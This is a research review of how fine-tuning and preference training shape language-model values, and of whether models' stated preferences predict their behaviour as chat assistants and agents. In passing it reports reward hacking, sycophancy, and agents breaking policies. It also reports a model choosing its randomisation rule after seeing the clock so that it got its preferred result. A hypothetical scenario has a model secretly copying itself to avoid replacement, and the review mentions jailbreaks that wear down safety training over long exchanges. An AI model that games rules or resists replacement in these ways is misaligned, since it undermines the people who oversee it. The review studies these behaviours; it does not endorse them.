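They tested the explanation by writing pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference training, increased support for immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answer was preferred. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Another method, PPO, hardly changed the stance in either direction, probably because it penalises a model for moving away from its starting point.

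Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the data more tightly. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models using five sequences of methods, each starting with supervised fine-tuning. Some sequences then added DPO, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or both.

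The score for a trained model is the share of its matching answers that match the first group:

Agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ count the answers that match each group's majority. If 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, a model that reproduced the mixture would score 0.7. On questions that the training data covered, all five training sequences produced models more lopsided than their data. The training sequence affected the size of this exaggeration more than the base model did. Repeating the experiment with new seeds did not remove it.

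Liu and colleagues then tried to undo the preferences in 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought all of them back to the middle. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started, and neutralising the most extreme models with DPO took a clear majority of opposing answers. For some starting points, no mixture restored balance when the training sequence included GRPO.

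Two models can also get the same survey score but differ in how easily an instruction changes their answers. Llama models that ended up leaning Democratic after two stages of training were told to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. This reversed 39% of the Democratic answers from models that were neutral after the first stage, but only 14% from models that already leaned Democratic by then.

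Preference training had a much larger effect in the item maps of Huang and Cai than in these results. For Tülu 3 8B, the score on opposing opinions rose from 0.44 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.85 after preference training. The most likely explanation for the difference is that preference training changes whatever traits differ between the paired answers it uses. For example, two answers may agree about immigration but differ in how readily they accommodate the user. However, nobody has checked this pair by pair for Tülu 3.

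### When a refusal looks like a value

A change in how willing a model is to answer can look like a change in dozens of values at once. Researchers found this when they tested OLMo 3 7B after each stage of its training. They gave it 43,960 requests in which two values conflict without being named, and ranked 265 values by how often the model's responses favored each one.

The ranking of values changed most during supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and little during the final reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning raised cautious values such as age-appropriateness. Preference training then lowered them and raised values such as luxury and sexual freedom.

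A second language model scored each response by comparing it with sample responses that ranged from strongly opposing a value to strongly favouring it. For some values, the most favourable sample was a refusal. A model that declined to reproduce a protected text, for example, would score highly on respect for intellectual property, whatever its reason.

Suppose that 100 requests each set a cautious value against a permissive one, and that a refusal counts as choosing the cautious value. One fine-tune refuses 10 requests and splits its other 90 answers evenly, so it is scored as choosing the cautious value 10 + 45 = 55 times. Another fine-tune of the same base model refuses 40 and splits its other 60 evenly, so it is scored as choosing the cautious value 40 + 30 = 70 times. Their scores differ by 15 percentage points, although both models favoured each side equally often when they answered.

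The effect also appears in models other than OLMo. For 12 leading commercial models, the researchers compared each model's ranking of values with how often a refusal was the best way to express each value. The two were strongly correlated for many of the models. The correlation was positive for Anthropic's Claude models, which ranked refusal-linked values high, and negative for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

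When the researchers rewrote the test so that neither the requests nor the sample responses invited refusals, the values still tended to move together, though less strongly. The pattern is therefore partly an artefact of scoring and partly a real tendency towards or away from caution. Because the values move together, the 265 scores provide far fewer than 265 independent pieces of evidence, and two fine-tunes of the same base model might differ on a hundred values because of a single habit, such as how cautious they are.

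Willingness to answer affects several of the comparisons between siblings. The safety scores that separate Tülu 3 from Hermes 3 come mostly from refusal tests, so they mostly measure whether a model will answer. The neutral stance that models learned from WildChat may be a milder case. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that it comes from GPT-3.5, the chatbot in those conversations, which tended to avoid taking sides. A model that imitates GPT-3.5 may have learned to decline political questions without acquiring a moderate view of immigration.

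Fine-tuning one base model on different data does not always produce models with different values. In the same research, three fine-tunes of the 8B Llama model were trained narrowly on bad advice, one each in medicine, finance and sport. The training pushed all three in much the same direction, and their rankings of values came out similar.

### What the base leaves behind

To detect inheritance, researchers need to compare models from different bases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with reward models, which are networks that score answers. Developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers and use the scores in place of human judgement when training a chat model. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it has a base too.

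The researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 variations on questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every possible one-token answer. They then checked how highly the models ranked words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list contains agency words such as "success" and "capability", which concern individual achievement, and the other contains communion words such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

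Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words (about achievement) higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, and ranked communion words (about love) lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if the models were responding to meaning. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model, so even the Llama group ranked communion words higher overall.

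Those ten models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained pairs of their own. They trained a small Llama and a small Gemma on the same 77,000 human preferences with the same settings. The gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed the same. With a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 preferences or more to remove most of the gap. Even then, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Llama and Gemma.

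The reward models in these experiments started as the Instruct versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of what they inherited could have come from Meta's and Google's post-training. But the purely pre-trained versions showed the same split in the probabilities they gave to the two kinds of word, so at least part of the difference arose before any post-training.

The inheritance is far from complete. In an earlier analysis of the ten reward models, also led by Christian, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently they ranked tokens. The rest must come from the data, the training method, model size and chance.

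Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the effects of the base model and the fine-tuning data more directly by swapping datasets between two bases, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. They fine-tuned each base on its own usual dataset and on the other's, with three seeds per combination, for a total of 12 models.

The study measured 32 cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement), not values. In a test of anchoring, for example, one version of a question asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model shows the bias if it names a larger share after reading the irrelevant number. It gets a score between −1 and 1 for each bias, and the 32 scores form its profile.

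The researchers then asked whether the profiles cluster by base or by dataset. They used the silhouette score, which for each model is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the model's average distance from the other models in its group, and b is its average distance from the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains little.

| How the 12 models are grouped | Silhouette | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
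|---|---|---|---|
| By base | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base clearly matters more than the data here, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same base were about 11% closer to each other than to models with the other base. Models with the same fine-tuning data were about 4% closer to each other than to the rest, and models grouped at random were about 1% closer.

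Some of the difference between fine-tunes is noise. Some biases were close to zero with one random seed and much larger with another. For each original pairing of base model and data, Itzhak and colleagues also compared the average of their three runs with the developer's released fine-tune. The correlations were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They call these strong, but a correlation of 0.59 accounts for only about a third of the variance. Their training was lighter than the developers', so this was not an exact replication. Still, if two models with the same base and the same data agree only this well, some of the gap between any two fine-tunes of one base is probably not due to their training recipes.

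The two bases were also unusually different, since T5 is an older model with a different architecture. This would make the influence of the base look larger than it would between two similar modern models. However, the researchers found the same pattern in models that other people had made by fine-tuning Llama 2 and Mistral, which are much more alike, on the same two datasets.

### Why the studies disagree

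Sibling studies and cross-base studies answer different questions. A model's score on some trait is roughly a sum:

score = contribution of the base + contribution of the recipe + interaction + chance

Fine-tunes of one base model get the same contribution from the base, so the gap between their scores doesn't show how large that contribution is. Suppose one base contributes 50 points and another 20, while one fine-tuning recipe adds 10 and another subtracts 10. The two fine-tunes of the first base score 60 and 40, a gap of 20 points. Two models with the first recipe but different bases score 60 and 30, a gap of 30. Someone who tested only the fine-tunes of the first base would see a large difference and could not tell that the base mattered more. This example leaves out interactions, which are effects that a recipe has on one base but not on another.

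So the hedging rates of the Llama fine-tunes are compatible with strong shared inheritance from the base model. The item maps are better evidence against it, at least for sycophancy, because the predictions would have succeeded if the fine-tunes had inherited a common pattern.

The traits also differ in how much post-training addresses them. Post-training data contain many examples of when to refuse, how to qualify a claim and how to treat a user's opinion, but they rarely teach a model to prefer freedom to love or to ignore an irrelevant figure such as 74%. A tendency from the base model can survive if nothing in post-training pushes against it, much as stances survived preference training when both answers in each pair took the same side. If goals work the same way, an inherited goal would be most likely to survive where post-training did not address it, but none of these studies measured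 goals.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because no developer decided which moral stories Hermes 3 should give way on, and the pattern still formed during post-training. The training method itself seems to matter. The best evidence for this comes from five versions of OLMo 3 7B whose developers skipped imitation and preference training and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using a different set of tasks for each version.

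The five reinforcement-learning versions of OLMo 3 7B kept much more of the base model's pattern than the ordinary Instruct and Think (reasoning) versions did. When Huang and Cai used the base to predict each version's item map, the scores were 0.94 for the version trained on mathematics, 0.91 for code, 0.81 for general tasks, 0.58 for a mixture and 0.33 for following instructions, compared with 0.09 for Instruct and 0.04 for Think. The five also resembled each other. When they predicted each one's map from the other four in turn, the best score was between 0.67 and 0.91.

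The figures come from conversations with plain speaker labels, and they depend on that format. In a chat format, the base model's scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.76. The contrast with ordinary post-training is smaller in that format, and it nearly disappears for the instruction-following version.

A plausible reason for the contrast is that reinforcement learning strengthens answers the network already produces, whereas imitation trains it to reproduce text from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of imitation erased old preferences that other methods left in place, which fits this explanation fairly well. The amount of training could also be responsible, because nobody matched the five versions with the ordinary ones on how much training changed the network. Few released models resemble these five, because most developers do not skip imitation.

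Models with different bases can also come to resemble each other. Liu and colleagues took pairs of Llama models that leaned towards opposite groups and had them answer 5,000 ordinary questions from each of three tests, on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. The students of the two teachers moved apart in the same direction as their teachers, even on opinion questions that the teachers' own training had not covered. The effect appeared in all three student models but was weakest in Qwen. Developers often train models on the output of other models, so two AIs with different bases may express similar values because they learned from the same teacher.

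## Do stated values predict what a model does?

The step from a model's answers to its behaviour is the easiest to test of all the steps from answers to goals. Researchers record what a model says about itself, or which outcomes it says it prefers, and then put the same model in a situation where those answers should affect what it does. The results depend heavily on what they ask and which behaviour they measure. Stated preferences predict a model's advice very well, but they predict the quality of its work poorly or not at all. A model's general description of its own character predicts almost nothing about its behaviour.

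### Consistent answers that miss the behaviour

A measurement is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what people use it to measure. It can be reliable without being valid. For example, shoe size can be measured very reliably, but it would be an invalid measure of honesty.

Earlier research found that personality questionnaires predict models' behaviour poorly, but those questionnaires were written for people. Models may describe themselves accurately, while concepts such as extraversion don't fit them. To rule this out, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras) used 300 new items about things that chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, in a fresh conversation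 each time. The answers formed five clusters, or traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity (preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help).

The answers were very reliable. One measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items for a trait agree with each other. For k items with an average correlation of r̄ between them, it is roughly

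α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

All five traits had an alpha of at least 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. Having many items tends to raise alpha, so guardedness, which has 16, reaches 0.94 with an average correlation between its items of only about 0.48. But the models' scores also barely changed when they retook the questionnaire.

To test whether the models' self-descriptions were valid, Contreras gave them 20 ordinary requests and collected 2,500 replies. 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same five traits, without seeing the self-descriptions. The correlation between the self-descriptions and these ratings averaged 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

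| Trait | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of the human ratings | Correlation after correction for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

If both questionnaire scores and human ratings follow bell curves with correlation r, then for two of these models picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher score also gets the higher rating is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 53% for a correlation of 0.09 and 63% for verbosity's correlation of 0.40.

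Could the relationship be strong but hidden by noise? Random error in either measurement pulls a correlation towards zero, and a standard formula estimates what it would be without the error:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the ratings)

The models' answers have a reliability of 0.93, so noise in them would lower a perfect correlation only to √0.93, or 0.96, and can't explain the average of 0.09. The human ratings are much noisier, but their noise would still leave a perfect correlation at 0.56 or more. For guardedness, correcting for both sources of noise makes the correlation slightly more negative, from −0.14 to −0.14 / √(0.94 × 0.62) = −0.18. People saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, but the models' answers did not match those differences. For example, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average,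 while people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its corrected correlation is fairly high, but with only 25 models, the interval around the uncorrected correlation of 0.40 includes zero. The score hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12), and it seems to measure unrequested extras more than length.

This is close to the comparison that the argument about siblings depends on, because it tests whether a model that scores higher than another also behaves differently. But the models came from 17 developers, so it is not a test of siblings. The survey format may also be at fault. When Contreras replaced the rating scales with short scenarios about the same tendencies, the new ranking of the models was unrelated to the old one, so the questionnaire may mainly measure how models fill in questionnaires.

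The choice of judge also matters. On responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it is a reason to be cautious about any study that checks a model's answers only against an AI judge.

Models' advice can also differ from their stated values. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman et al., 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. Models often agreed that one should think before acting, then recommended the impulsive option. Even where people split evenly between the two options, ten models from different families agreed with each other at least 83% of the time, so models that describe themselves differently may still give the same advice.

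### Preferences, advice and test scores

A model can choose between outcomes without having to describe itself, and its choices do predict some behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers asked five models which of two possible recipients of a donation they preferred, for every pair among 72 recipients. They also asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

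In separate conversations, the models then advised a simulated user on which of two recipients to support. This advice correlated almost perfectly with the preferences (0.94 to 0.98). When the user had $100,000 to distribute, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

This is good evidence that the preferences are stable from one conversation to another, but "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are very similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. Refusals are a more interesting test because nobody directly asked the models for an opinion about the recipients. The models often declined to give advice, so Slama and colleagues repeated each request until they got an answer and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often for recipients they preferred less, with correlations of 0.57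 to 0.83.

The preferences had much less effect on how well the models performed. In one test, a user in a competition would donate the prize to a named recipient if the model answered reading questions correctly. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For the model with the strongest positive relationship, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%.

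Slama and colleagues also gave the models tools and longer tasks involving web research or hacking challenges. They found no difference between tasks that would benefit the five most preferred recipients and those that would benefit the five least preferred. They warn that this part of the study was too small to detect a small effect.

Another weakness of tests with correct answers is that models presumably already do their best on them. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, Ackerman's essay about a later experiment, reports that the strongest appeal for effort the team could devise did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. If models were already doing their best, a preferred cause could not raise their scores either, and the lack of an effect on the longer tasks is weak evidence that the models did not care.

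### Does a promised outcome make a model work harder?

The later experiment used tasks where effort makes a visible difference. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven models wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English.

Zhou and Ackerman first measured each model's preferences using Mazeika and colleagues' method, in which the model chooses between pairs of outcomes. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among various nationalities, religions and animals. The preferences were coherent by the usual standard, since a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back.

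Each model then wrote pairs of entries for an imaginary competition. The two prompts in a pair differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the entry won. One promised an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the entries in both orders without seeing the promises, and the majority decided the winner. Across 8,400 pairs, leaving out ties, the entry written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

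The same procedure easily detected other influences:

| Difference between the two prompts | Which entry the percentage refers to | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plain request for maximum effort, or none | Request for effort | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer, or a "skilled" one | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

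Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. A larger gap between the outcomes in a pair did not lead to more wins, so similarity between the outcomes probably wasn't the reason. The models wrote better when asked for effort, so they had not already been writing as well as they could. Letting them reason before they wrote the essays made no difference.

The result counts strongly against the idea that a ranking recovered from A-or-B choices works as a general source of motivation. The top of the confidence interval is only 3.6 points above chance, while asking for effort moved the result by 26.8 points. If the fitted utilities worked like a person's desires, promising to save a thousand lives should have produced a better essay than promising something the model ranked far lower.

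The models may still have goals. A conscientious translator works equally hard for clients she likes and dislikes, but still has preferences about how their disputes turn out. Developers train models to do good work on every request, which could stop a model's preferences from affecting the quality of its work without removing those preferences. The experiment also measured only preferences about lives and policies, so its ranking would not have included a goal such as getting a high score or continuing to run.

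The models may also have doubted that any sponsor existed. Ackerman replies in *Do LLMs Have Desires* that harmful outcomes did change the quality of the writing in the same setting, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first point is weaker than it looks, because one harmful outcome was research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, and mentioning this could trigger trained caution whether or not the model expected anyone to fund it.

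In the pairs with the largest gaps in ranking, the preferred side did win more often. Ackerman traces this entirely to policies, where the models seemed to write worse for the ones they ranked lowest. So strong dislike may reduce quality even though strong liking does not raise it. The experiment left out the most capable models of the time because of their cost.

### Where preferences do influence behaviour

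A preference might have more influence when nothing else decides the answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, the models had to settle an argument among friends by picking one of two activities completely at random. The picks were far from random. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

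The researchers then gave GPT-5.5 tools that would have made a fair choice easy. With a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often read the time and only then decided which digits would stand for which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14.

Choosing the rule after seeing the time looks a little like pursuing a goal, since the model changed its method to get the outcome it preferred. But it mostly stopped doing this when the coin gave a clear answer, so the preference was weak enough for an obvious rule to override it. The ratings could also partly reflect what the model thought best for the friends. Betley and colleagues tested this and found that the model's own preferences were usually the better explanation, but the two sets of ratings were too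 similar for the test to be conclusive.

In an exploratory experiment from the same study, a model had to send a small sum in bitcoin with a tool that always failed, and the researchers counted how many times it tried. Models tried more times for recipients they said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were fewer than 20 recipients, so the 0.42 correlation could well be due to chance. Caution about dubious recipients might also explain some of the pattern, although the researchers excluded outright refusals. Still, stated liking predicted how models used a tool over many steps, without their being told to act on their preferences.

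These results conflict with the essay experiment less than they seem to. Writing a worse essay is failing at the task, but picking a preferred activity or giving up early on a payment that keeps failing is not obviously bad work, so there is little reason to expect helpfulness training to prevent it. The experiments also used different models, and Zhou and Ackerman's seven included small ones such as GPT-5.4 mini. Neither team ran both kinds of test on the same models, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the task and how much from the model.

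Preferences inferred from a model's answers can also mispredict its choices. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models answered questions designed to reveal their preferences and then played strategic games. In the games, they favoured their own payoff more, and showed less concern for other players and the environment, than their answers had suggested. Their choices in one game helped predict their choices in another.

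### Is a model's account of itself about that model?

A model may predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything about itself. For example, if it says that it tends to give in when users push back, it could be right simply because most chat models do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separated self-knowledge from predictions that are true of most models by asking the same questions about someone else.

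The study used nine behavioural tests and models from six developers. The sycophancy test, for example, measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. The model then predicted those rates, and the study calculated the correlation between its predictions and its actual behaviour. In a parallel version, the question was about "capable AI agents in general".

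| What the model was shown | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

With the exact test questions, the average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at 0.35, better than the model's own answers did. Models seem to answer questions about themselves using a rough theory of how AI assistants behave in general.

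That would not be surprising if all models behaved alike, because no model would then have individual tendencies to know about. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model, after first allowing for noise. If a model gives way in 6 of 20 trials on chemistry, another 20 trials might give 4 or 8, so even a forecaster who knew the model's exact tendencies would not match the measurements perfectly. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation such a forecaster could expect. It has the same role as the square root of the ratings' reliability in the correction formula.

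Next they calculated r_pool, the correlation between one model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others. The model-specific share is

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Dividing r_pool by c corrects for noise, and squaring the result gives the share of repeatable variation that the other models account for. The rest is specific to the individual model. For example, if r_pool is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the other models account for 44% and the model-specific share is 56%.

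The share was about 0.04 for how difficult a model found different academic subjects, since nearly all models struggle with the same ones. It was about 0.10 for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and about 0.97 for tests of whether an agent breaks the policies it should follow. In the policy tests, knowing when other models misbehaved barely helped predict when a given model would.

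We can learn little from a model's failure to predict its own behavior where the share is 0.04, because almost nothing about that behavior was individual to the model. The models' predictions were also poor where the share is 0.97 and there was much more to report. On the policy tests, showing a model the test material raised the correlation only to between 0.11 and 0.22. However, the model saw only the opening of each task in those tests, and it is hard to predict a long interaction from its start.

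Models can therefore differ a lot as agents without this showing in how they describe themselves. The share among models trained from the same base is unknown, because the models studied mostly had different bases. The estimate is also an upper limit, and it depends on which models are included.

The one consistent effect of naming the model in the question was to make the answer more flattering. On harmful behaviours, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. More capable models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

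Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in those records, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before the training.

### When answers do predict behaviour

Some of the failures may come from asking questions that are too broad. In *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), 12 models took a standard personality test and then performed tasks that measured behaviour such as risk-taking and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction that human studies suggest, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly in people too, with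 correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

Many of the same researchers tried narrower questions in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), such as whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in the card game it is about to play, rather than whether it sees itself as cautious. They tested 11 models on four behaviours, changing settings such as the system prompt, and checked whether a model acted more carefully in the settings where it expressed a stronger intention to be careful.

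When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 across three of the behaviours, compared with roughly 0.25 to 0.50 for people. Even then, the broad personality test predicted almost nothing. So models' behaviour can match what they say about as well as people's does, at least while their earlier answers are still in the conversation.

The researchers then put the questions and the task in separate conversations:

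| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving way to someone else's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared. The models' answers stayed fairly similar from one conversation to the next, but how sycophantic a model was in one conversation did not predict how sycophantic it would be in the other. Without the earlier answers, then, there was no stable tendency to predict. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that those answers had been acting as a weak instruction.

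The link for honesty mostly survived, which is the study's best evidence that an answer can reflect a lasting disposition. The researchers still call it provisional because the study's design did not allow one of their checks. The link for implicit bias also survived, but in the opposite direction from what the answers would suggest: when models expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, they made more stereotyped associations. This link can help predict behavior once the reversal is known, but it doesn't support taking the answers at face value.

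The averages also hide large differences between models. Only two of the 11, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate. The correlation for one Qwen model fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Researchers who validate a questionnaire on one model therefore can't assume that it works on another, and the study gives no particular reason to expect models from the same family to be an exception. The study also compared each model with itself under different settings, so even its strongest correlations don't show that a difference between two models' answers predicts a difference in their behaviour.

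In the last part of the experiment, each model played 30 characters. This made its answers more consistent between conversations and often more varied between characters, but it did not create links to behaviour where they had been missing. For honesty, it weakened the link from 0.53 to 0.38. One network can evidently give many distinct and stable accounts of its values without its behaviour varying to match.

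## Do chat results carry over to agents?

Most tests that compare a model's answers with its behaviour still take place in conversation. A difference between two sibling models' chat answers might persist, shrink or reverse when the models run as agents.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that chat answers are a poor guide to how agents behave. They criticise tests in which researchers give a model a short description of a situation, usually with a fixed list of responses, and treat its single reply as evidence of how it would act. They include the tests by Mazeika and colleagues, in which a model chooses between two outcomes.

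### What a questionnaire takes for granted

Tests of chat models' values rely on scaffold-generalization (a model's answers match what it does inside a scaffold) and situation-generalization (what it does in some situations extends to the others that matter). For example, a model might say it would never delete a failing test. If it deletes one when it runs as a coding agent, scaffold-generalization has failed. If it leaves the test alone but changes an inconvenient figure in a sales report, situation-generalization has failed.

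Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a few tests reveal as much about an agent as a few test drives reveal about a car, because an agent's behaviour is more complex than a car's, which is much the same on most roads. Serious lapses may also be rare, and a handful can make an agent unsafe even if it behaves well the rest of the time. Tests of agents have these problems too, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on scaffold-generalization.

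They illustrate this by presenting the same news in two ways. In the tidy version, a model reads that it writes code and runs experiments inside an AI company, and that it has found an email about its replacement. The email says that the company will retire its weights (its parameters) tomorrow and replace it with a version that has had more safety training. The model also reads that it could secretly copy itself and keep pursuing its goals, and then has to answer whether it will.

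In the cluttered version, an agent receives the contents of a workspace, including staff arranging lunch, jokes about a rival's new agent, a fire safety policy, and a file explaining how to update the company's internal models. An email about model sizes and uptime also mentions that the company will switch to a new version tomorrow. Nobody tells the agent that it is the model being replaced, mentions copying, or asks it anything.

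The inputs are therefore very different. The dilemma isolates the relevant facts and makes the moral issue obvious, while the agent has to notice one sentence in an email and work out that it matters. The possible outputs also differ, because the model can only agree or decline. The agent can issue any sequence of commands, each of which (opening the update instructions, listing a folder) may look harmless.

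The dilemma also ends after one reply, whereas an agent receives the result of each action and can try something else. Finally, the internal processing differs, because a scaffold may prompt the model to plan, store notes and retrieve them later, so its later actions depend on its earlier notes. This difference has shrunk, since many chat models now reason at length before they answer.

An answer could still predict behaviour if the model reacted to a description as it would to the real situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think this unlikely, because small changes of wording often change a model's answers and because models can sometimes tell a test from real use. An answer could also predict behaviour if the model could forecast its own actions. Blandfort and Pawar's results on this are discouraging. Such a forecast is also difficult because the simplified dilemma leaves out so much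 detail that the model would have to predict what it would do in every workspace that fits the description.

### What the evidence against questionnaires shows

Much of the evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite is about capability. In one experiment, a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of date-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. In another, a scaffold that organised a model's reasoning raised its success rate at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results show that tools and scaffolds can make a model more capable, which doesn't imply that they change its goals.

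Evidence about misuse is more relevant, because refusal rates are among the measurements that differ between sibling models. Attackers get past a model's safety training more easily over a long exchange, and agents often carry out harmful requests that the same models refuse in chat. But an agent that gives in to an attacker is pursuing the attacker's aim, so its compliance doesn't show that it has a different goal of its own.

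The most relevant evidence concerns how models tend to behave when nobody is attacking them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that models given safety training on chat prompts have been found to still misbehave in agentic tasks. They call their arguments and evidence preliminary, and say it is an open empirical question whether answers generalise to agents.

Their argument is also about one model at a time, while the argument about siblings is about the difference between two. A difference can survive even if neither model's score does. As a rough sum,

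score of a model in a setting = model effect + setting effect + interaction

The interaction is whatever the setting does to this model but not to others. Subtracting one sibling's score from the other's removes the setting effect:

gap in a setting = difference in model effects + difference in interactions

Suppose sibling model A refuses 60% of a set of requests in chat and sibling model B refuses 30%. If a scaffold lowers both rates by 20 points, they refuse 40% and 10%, and the gap is still 30 points. If it lowers A's rate by 40 points and B's by 10, both refuse 20% and the gap is gone. So whether a gap between siblings carries over depends on whether scaffolds affect different models differently.

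### Do scaffolds affect all models alike?

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put questions from four safety tests to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points. One was ReAct, in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, and the other had several agents work together. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate workers and combines the results. It lowered the average by 7.3 points.

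Map-reduce also usually dropped the multiple-choice options before the workers saw the question, so they answered an open question instead. Gringras found separately that replacing multiple choice with open answers could change safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, although part of this came from scoring the two formats differently. This fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's emphasis on inputs, since the software around a model seems to matter less than what the model reads.

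The averages hide large differences in how individual models were affected. On a sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. The gap between the two models moved by 35.6 points, although neither model had changed. This was a mild test, because the models were still answering benchmark questions rather than working as agents.

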